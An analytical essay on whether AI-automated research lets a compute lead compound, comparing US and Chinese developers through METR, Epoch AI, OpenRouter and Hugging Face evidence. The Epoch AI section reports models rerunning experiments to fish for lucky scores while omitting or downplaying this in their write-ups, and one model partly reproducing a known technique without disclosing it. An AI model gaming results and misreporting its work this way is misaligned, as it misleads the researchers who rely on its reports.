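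The growth in AI's contribution to research is harder to dismiss than its current level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a few months of data is risky, especially if the easiest work to automate came first. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop at Georgetown University, describes disagreement between experts who expect fully automated research and those who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

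### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

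The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case its speed-up is overstated. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The lower figure may be more relevant to the contest with China, since it comes closer to describing the whole frontier.

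*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also supplied the data, and reports of fast progress could help it attract investors and argue for tighter controls. But METR took no payment beyond free use of Claude, and it has contradicted Anthropic before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible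 that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast people work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the size of that change. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

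1. Capability depends on both methods and training compute. If methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
2. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour. Labour therefore has to grow by a factor of between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9.
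3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to sustain the pace. Cotra settles on about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

Tadepalli objects that compute probably increased along with labour, because a company whose researchers have many more ideas will want to give them more chips to test those ideas. He calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to under half. His formula for software progress, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, shows roughly why. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

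If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic was able to speed up because it had extra chips for experiments, and a developer without them would have benefited less from the same AI. AI would then be a less impressive researcher than METR's figure suggests, and compute would matter more.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do research without people. Epoch chose a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on it, to invent something that worked as well. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

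Neither model came close to matching the human technique. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. At similar running times, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by reusing older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A laboratory that used such work would need people to check every result, which limits how much it could gain by adding more AI researchers.

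Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper. Astra scored best by partly reproducing the human technique, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing a known idea was still difficult.

Epoch's test covered only one task and a handful of models, and Epoch says recent models score far better than those of a year ago. The result does not contradict METR, because Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and discard the bad answers, while the models in Epoch's test had to do everything. AI can greatly speed up good researchers before it can replace them. Until it can replace them, a country's supply of human researchers limits how much research it can do with its chips, and China has plenty of good researchers.

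In his essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang observes that American laboratories attract Chinese researchers partly by offering access to much more compute. A compute lead can therefore give a country more human researchers as well as more AI research labour.

### Substitutes or complements

The compounding argument rests on an economic question: how far can extra research labour make up for a shortage of compute for experiments? Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

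research progress ∝ [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

L is research labour, human and AI, K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a team short of chips can make up much of the loss by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a team that adds labour without compute soon has more ideas than it can test. When σ equals 1, the function becomes the simpler formula that Cotra and Tadepalli use, in which each input is raised to a fixed power.

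When σ is 0, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress. A discussion of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa applies this to programming. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding could at most double their output.

As a hypothetical example of what σ means for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, suppose that each side has one unit of human labour and that a equals 0.5. AI adds nine units of labour for the leader. For the rival, it adds 0.9 units if AI labour is proportional to compute, or nine if the rival somehow runs as many AI researchers as the leader.

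| | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's pace, people only | 43% of leader's | 32% | 18% |
| Leader's speed-up from AI | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Rival's pace, AI labour in proportion to compute | 17% of leader's | 14% | 10% |
| Rival's pace, as much AI labour as the leader | 70% of leader's | 32% | 11% |

The rival falls further behind in all three cases when its AI labour is proportional to its compute. Equal human talent used to partly offset its shortage of chips, but it offsets less when most of the labour also runs on chips. If labour and compute are complements, the rival is already far behind and AI changes little, because experiments limit both sides. The leader accelerates most if they are substitutes, but a rival that can find enough AI researchers elsewhere keeps up fairly well.

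The evidence on σ is mixed. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and researchers as the relative cost of the two changed. When they measured research compute in the ordinary way, σ was well above 1, meaning that compute and researchers are substitutes. But the estimate fell to near zero, meaning that they are strong complements, when compute was measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run.

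Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and anyone who confidently predicts how far a compute lead will compound is assuming an answer to that question. Barnett found that about half of 36 published innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which favours the first version. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale, favour the second. Four companies are also a very small sample, and all the data from them predates the period in which AI did much of the research.

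### How a follower could keep up

If the leader finds methods faster, its rivals may benefit too. The calculations above treat each side's research as separate, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have built on published Western work and on each other's. The leader also has to find new ideas, which get harder to find as its research speeds up.

How much rivals learn from the leader depends on how much it hides. Anthropic's redactions suggest it is keeping methods secret because they would help rivals.

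Open weights offer another way to keep up, because anyone can download a capable model and run it as an AI researcher. China should be able to run enough copies. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so writing a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. At the speed V3's chips reached in training, one chip could perform enough operations for about 1,600 tokens a second. If a real service reaches only a tenth of that, one percent of China's chips, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents, could still keep roughly 30,000 copies of K3 writing 100 tokens a second around the clock.

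The quality of those researchers is a bigger problem. K3 scores well below Claude Fable 5.2. It also scores below Fable 5, which failed Epoch's test. If a model cannot judge which ideas are worth testing, running thousands of copies of it would mostly produce more ideas to test, and testing them takes chips. According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese developers also seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If they do, each will have to develop its own AI researchers.

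A rival can also put a larger share of its compute into research. If this narrows the leader's advantage in research compute from 10:1 to 4:1, the rival's pace rises from 32 to 50 percent of the leader's in the σ = 1 case with equal labour. The rival loses customers by doing this, and the leader can do the same if it decides that research has become more valuable than sales.

### What 2027 could show

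The lag estimates made so far assume that Chinese developers keep improving at about their old speed. On that basis a Chinese model would match Fable 5.2 around October 2027, 11 months after its release. If the frontier keeps moving faster than its Chinese followers, that wait grows. A leader moving at twice the follower's speed makes two years of the follower's progress every year, so it adds 12 months to the lag each year:

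| US pace relative to China's | Wait to match the US frontier, late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 1.4 times (METR's figure for all developers) | 11 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's figure for Anthropic) | 11 months | 22 months | 33 months |

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible if American developers keep the speed-up and Chinese developers get none of it. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with Chinese developers, so the assumption about Chinese developers is untested.

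If both sides accelerated equally, the lag in months would shrink while the gap in capability stayed the same. A shorter lag in 2027 therefore would not prove that compute had stopped mattering.

The most informative evidence will be whether Chinese developers speed up once they have AI researchers as good as those that seem to have accelerated Anthropic. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in February 2026, and Claude's share of the company's research rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent over the following six months. Trend lines drawn in July projected that a Chinese model would reach Mythos's level between late December 2026 and early March 2027. If progress depends mainly on the quality of the AI researchers, it should accelerate visibly in China during 2027.

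Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, while the US frontier has recently gained about twice as fast. If the best Chinese models gain close to 28 points in 2027, automated research is spreading to developers with far fewer chips. If Chinese developers have models as good as Mythos and still gain only 14 points, a shortage of compute for experiments is the likely reason, and the gap between Chinese and US models would grow from nearly 17 points, the difference between K3 and Fable 5.2, to about 31. If the US frontier falls back to 14 points a year, the acceleration that METR measured was temporary. A single release would not be enough to show which of these is happening, because the margin of error for one model's score is several points.

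Policy will make it harder to compare American and Chinese developers. Washington restricted rented chips in November 2026 and may cut off more access to American models. Either could slow Chinese developers even if research did not compound. Comparisons within each country avoid some of this problem. Google has more compute than Anthropic or OpenAI but trailed both on SemiAnalysis's hardest test in November. If a compute lead grows through automated research, Google should be catching up by the end of 2027, and Alibaba, with its much larger supply of chips, should be pulling away from Moonshot.

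## What counts as leadership

The compute argument's fourth premise is that the side with the most capable models leads in AI. Leadership can also mean using AI most widely at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, or turning it into military and intelligence advantage, so even a capability lead of several years would not settle who leads. Compute matters more for some of these than for others, and neither country leads in all of them.

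| Meaning of leadership | How much compute matters | Who led in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | A lot, for research as well as training | The US, by months |
| Widest use at home | A lot for large models, little for small ones in factories | Unclear: the US has more compute, China more industry |
| Supplying other countries | Little for publishing weights, a lot for selling a service | China in open-weight models, the US in revenue |
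| Military and intelligence use | A lot for hacking, probably less for drones | The US in hacking, otherwise unclear |

### The most capable model

The US leads on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores nearly 17 points above Kimi K3. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, puts the best open-weight models only two to five months behind the best closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

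Developers need a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but the size of one training run predicts little about who leads. In *Two Loops* (2026), Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares the largest runs of 2025. Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

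### How many AI workers a country can run

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but argued that the United States would still lead. The forecast overestimated China's progress, since Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind when it came out that November, but Heim's argument doesn't depend on the forecast.

Heim treats AI systems as virtual employees. The number a country can run depends on its chips:

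AI workers = compute available for inference / compute each worker uses

With eight times as much compute, the US would have eight times as many AI workers as China if their models were equally good and efficient and both countries used the same share of their compute for inference. A more efficient Chinese model would reduce that ratio only until American companies ran it too, which open weights let them do immediately.

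Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many copies or try many new designs. Moonshot paused subscriptions after K3, which fits that description.

Compute limits how many AI workers a country can run, but not every country will reach its limit. Some American chips serve foreign customers. Chips can also sit idle. Luong reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, even though local governments had offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. Companies also need time to find work that AI does well and to reorganise around it.

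### China's factories and the two loops

Kyle Chan, who gave the Brookings analysis as testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said China was "running several different AI races". One is to build AI into physical products. The Chinese company Unitree, for example, said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robot makers can also draw on China's suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric cars. Chan still considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving. He expects American robot companies to struggle more with mass production than with software.

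Luong explains how wide use could improve Chinese AI through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a developer publishes a model's weights, other developers adapt the model, and their published versions give everyone a better starting point. In the physical loop, factories and logistics companies use AI, collect data from their operations and train better models, which can then do harder jobs.

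Small models connect the two loops. A factory can take an open model, train it further on pictures from its own production line and run it on cheap local hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argued that small models could handle most subtasks in agent systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models.

If that is right, much industrial work will not depend on the total national compute that Heim emphasises. Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control system from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 3 percent as many operations per token as Kimi K3. Luong concludes that US export controls, which target the chips used for frontier training, are poorly suited to slowing the physical loop.

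But the evidence that the physical loop produces better AI is thin. In Luong's main example, AI inspection at a factory in Guangdong cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. These results don't show that the factory's data improved later models. Factories also have reasons to keep their data from competitors. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

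The digital loop has a similar weakness, because a company that downloads Qwen and runs it privately sends nothing back to Alibaba. Neither Luong nor Chan compares how much AI the two countries use, so the case that China leads at home rests on its policies and its industrial base.

### Downloads, tokens and revenue abroad

China has a clear lead in supplying open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of its downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's.

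Alibaba's Qwen accounts for much of this. Hugging Face's figures for 2026, published by August, show about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. By the autumn, developers had also published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen.

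Downloads mostly reflect the use of small models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, while those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. The article also reports that most American open models of over 100 billion parameters released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. But that count includes simple conversions to another file format or chip, so it exaggerates American dependence on Chinese models.

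Token traffic is a better measure of how much people use large models. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use models from many companies through one connection. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78 percent of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 percent a year earlier. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven Chinese developers account for 83 percent of open-weight tokens. If that share held in late November, Chinese models processed about 65 percent of the platform's tokens.

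Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November were Chinese, up from one a year earlier. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models.

American companies still earn most of the money. Closed models, most of them American, took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter:

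| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78% | 22% |
| Share of spending | just over 25% | nearly 75% |

Customers therefore paid about ten times as much per token for closed models. The largest category of spending was writing software. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that money and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, according to another article from the state news site, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

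Token counts also overstate how much work a model does, because agents resend the same instructions and files at every step. Accounts that behaved like agents used 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21 percent of the requests. OpenRouter's data also leave out the developers' own services, cloud platforms and chatbots. Its customers can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest, which probably favours Chinese developers.

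Business use is more mixed than the token counts suggest. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla promotes open source, so it had no reason to exaggerate that weakness. However, the survey covers open models from every country, not just China. Some American companies do rely on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service.

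According to Taboga, free models have not driven out paid ones because customers often buy a whole service, with a contract they trust and links to software they already use, and switching is costly. Use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1, as use of open models also rose. He expects a pattern like that of open-source software in the 1990s, when profits survived but free programs shifted them to support services, infrastructure and customer relationships.

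Publishing weights takes little compute once the model exists, because whoever runs the model supplies the chips. Those chips are often in American data centres, so a popular Chinese model can increase demand for American compute. China also gains less leverage from open weights than from a service, because it cannot take back a downloaded model, whereas an American company can refuse to serve a customer. But a widely used model can still spread its developer's technical standards and political limits, and Luong warns that some Chinese models censor topics to satisfy Beijing.

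### Many developers or a few champions

China's position depends less on any single company than America's does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of token usage on OpenRouter. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and the model reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026.

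Gul argues that having several AI companies gives China no single point of failure. If DeepSeek's next design worked poorly, Alibaba or Moonshot might still release a strong model. Different companies can also lead in different products, as ByteDance has with its video generator Seedance.

The disadvantage is that these companies split a small national supply of chips, and each has to pay for its own experiments and staff. They also take customers from one another, as investors seem to have feared when K3 came out. Having many developers therefore helps China more with adoption and supply than with building the best model, which may require more compute than most of these companies can get.

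### When a cheaper model is enough

Two tests in Hugging Face's autumn report show how much leadership depends on the task. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

A customer who gets one attempt should count the cost of failure as well as the price:

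expected cost = price of an attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

On DeepSWE, Fable costs $9.42 more per attempt and fails one percentage point less often. It is worth the extra money only if a failure costs the customer more than:

$9.42 / 0.01 = $942

A gap of one point may also be due to chance. On the science test the gap is 50 points, so paying $10 more for Astra would be worthwhile if a failure cost just $20. A cheap model is even more attractive when the customer can easily check answers and try again. Programmers can often do that by running automatic tests, but a scientist may need weeks in the laboratory to find out that an answer was wrong.

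This calculation no longer holds when there is an opponent. A company that summarises documents with last year's model is no worse off because a rival has a better one, but a bank defending its network is more exposed if attackers have a model that finds flaws its own model misses. In that kind of contest, even a lead of months can matter a lot.

### Military use and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, is the clearest case so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

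Trend lines drawn in July projected that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would come nine to 11 months after it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and was more cautious about the value of that lead. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Defenders also have to use the head start to fix flaws. By November, Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck in Infosecurity Magazine. If many of those are still open when rivals have similar models, much of the head start will have been wasted. The US government also did not control the head start, because a private company decided who got access.

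Other military uses may not need the best model. Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, and even if the purchases show what the army hopes to do, they don't show how well the models work. DeepSeek would still be a sensible choice because its open weights let an army modify the model and run it on an isolated network without the developer's help, though any other army can do the same.

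A drone has room for only a small chip, so a modest model that fits on board may be more useful than a frontier model in a distant data centre. Intelligence agencies, however, collect far more text and images than people can review. For them, the number of AI workers they can run may matter more than a few months' lead in quality, and that would favour the country with more compute.

Anthropic expects governments to deploy new capabilities such as autonomous targeting "in weeks, not years". If so, short leads would matter throughout the armed forces. That speed is plausible for hacking tools, which are only software, but less so for drone swarms, because an army also has to manufacture the drones, test them and train people to use them.

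### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can also use its lead to take more time to test and secure each model without falling behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would make this harder, because companies would hurry their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that a large lead would give the US more influence in safety talks with China.

Anthropic has tried a small version of this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues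 during the delay.

For such a delay, the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival that does not slow down. For Anthropic, that rival is OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November. A single company therefore cannot use America's lead over China to slow down without falling behind its American rivals, unless they slow down too.

Amodei has proposed a law that would require American developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese models are five to nine months behind, one such wait would use up between a fifth and three-fifths of the American lead. Several waits in a row could use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their pace, but they might slow down because they learn from American models and would have less to learn from during a pause.

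A lead may also intensify the race. The country behind may see the lead as a threat and speed up, and the leader may then use its advantage to extend the lead instead of slowing down. Chan's account of the chip controls supports this concern. He says they "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made semiconductor self-sufficiency a national priority. Mythos also caused alarm. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

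Anthropic's evidence on Chinese safety practice does not settle whether a larger lead would help. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for US models. Being behind had not made these developers careful. Chan recommends that the United States and China share safety protocols and communicate directly, even while they compete.

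A pause is more likely to calm a rival that can verify it. Anthropic announced its delay publicly, but nobody in Beijing can easily check how much research continues inside the company.
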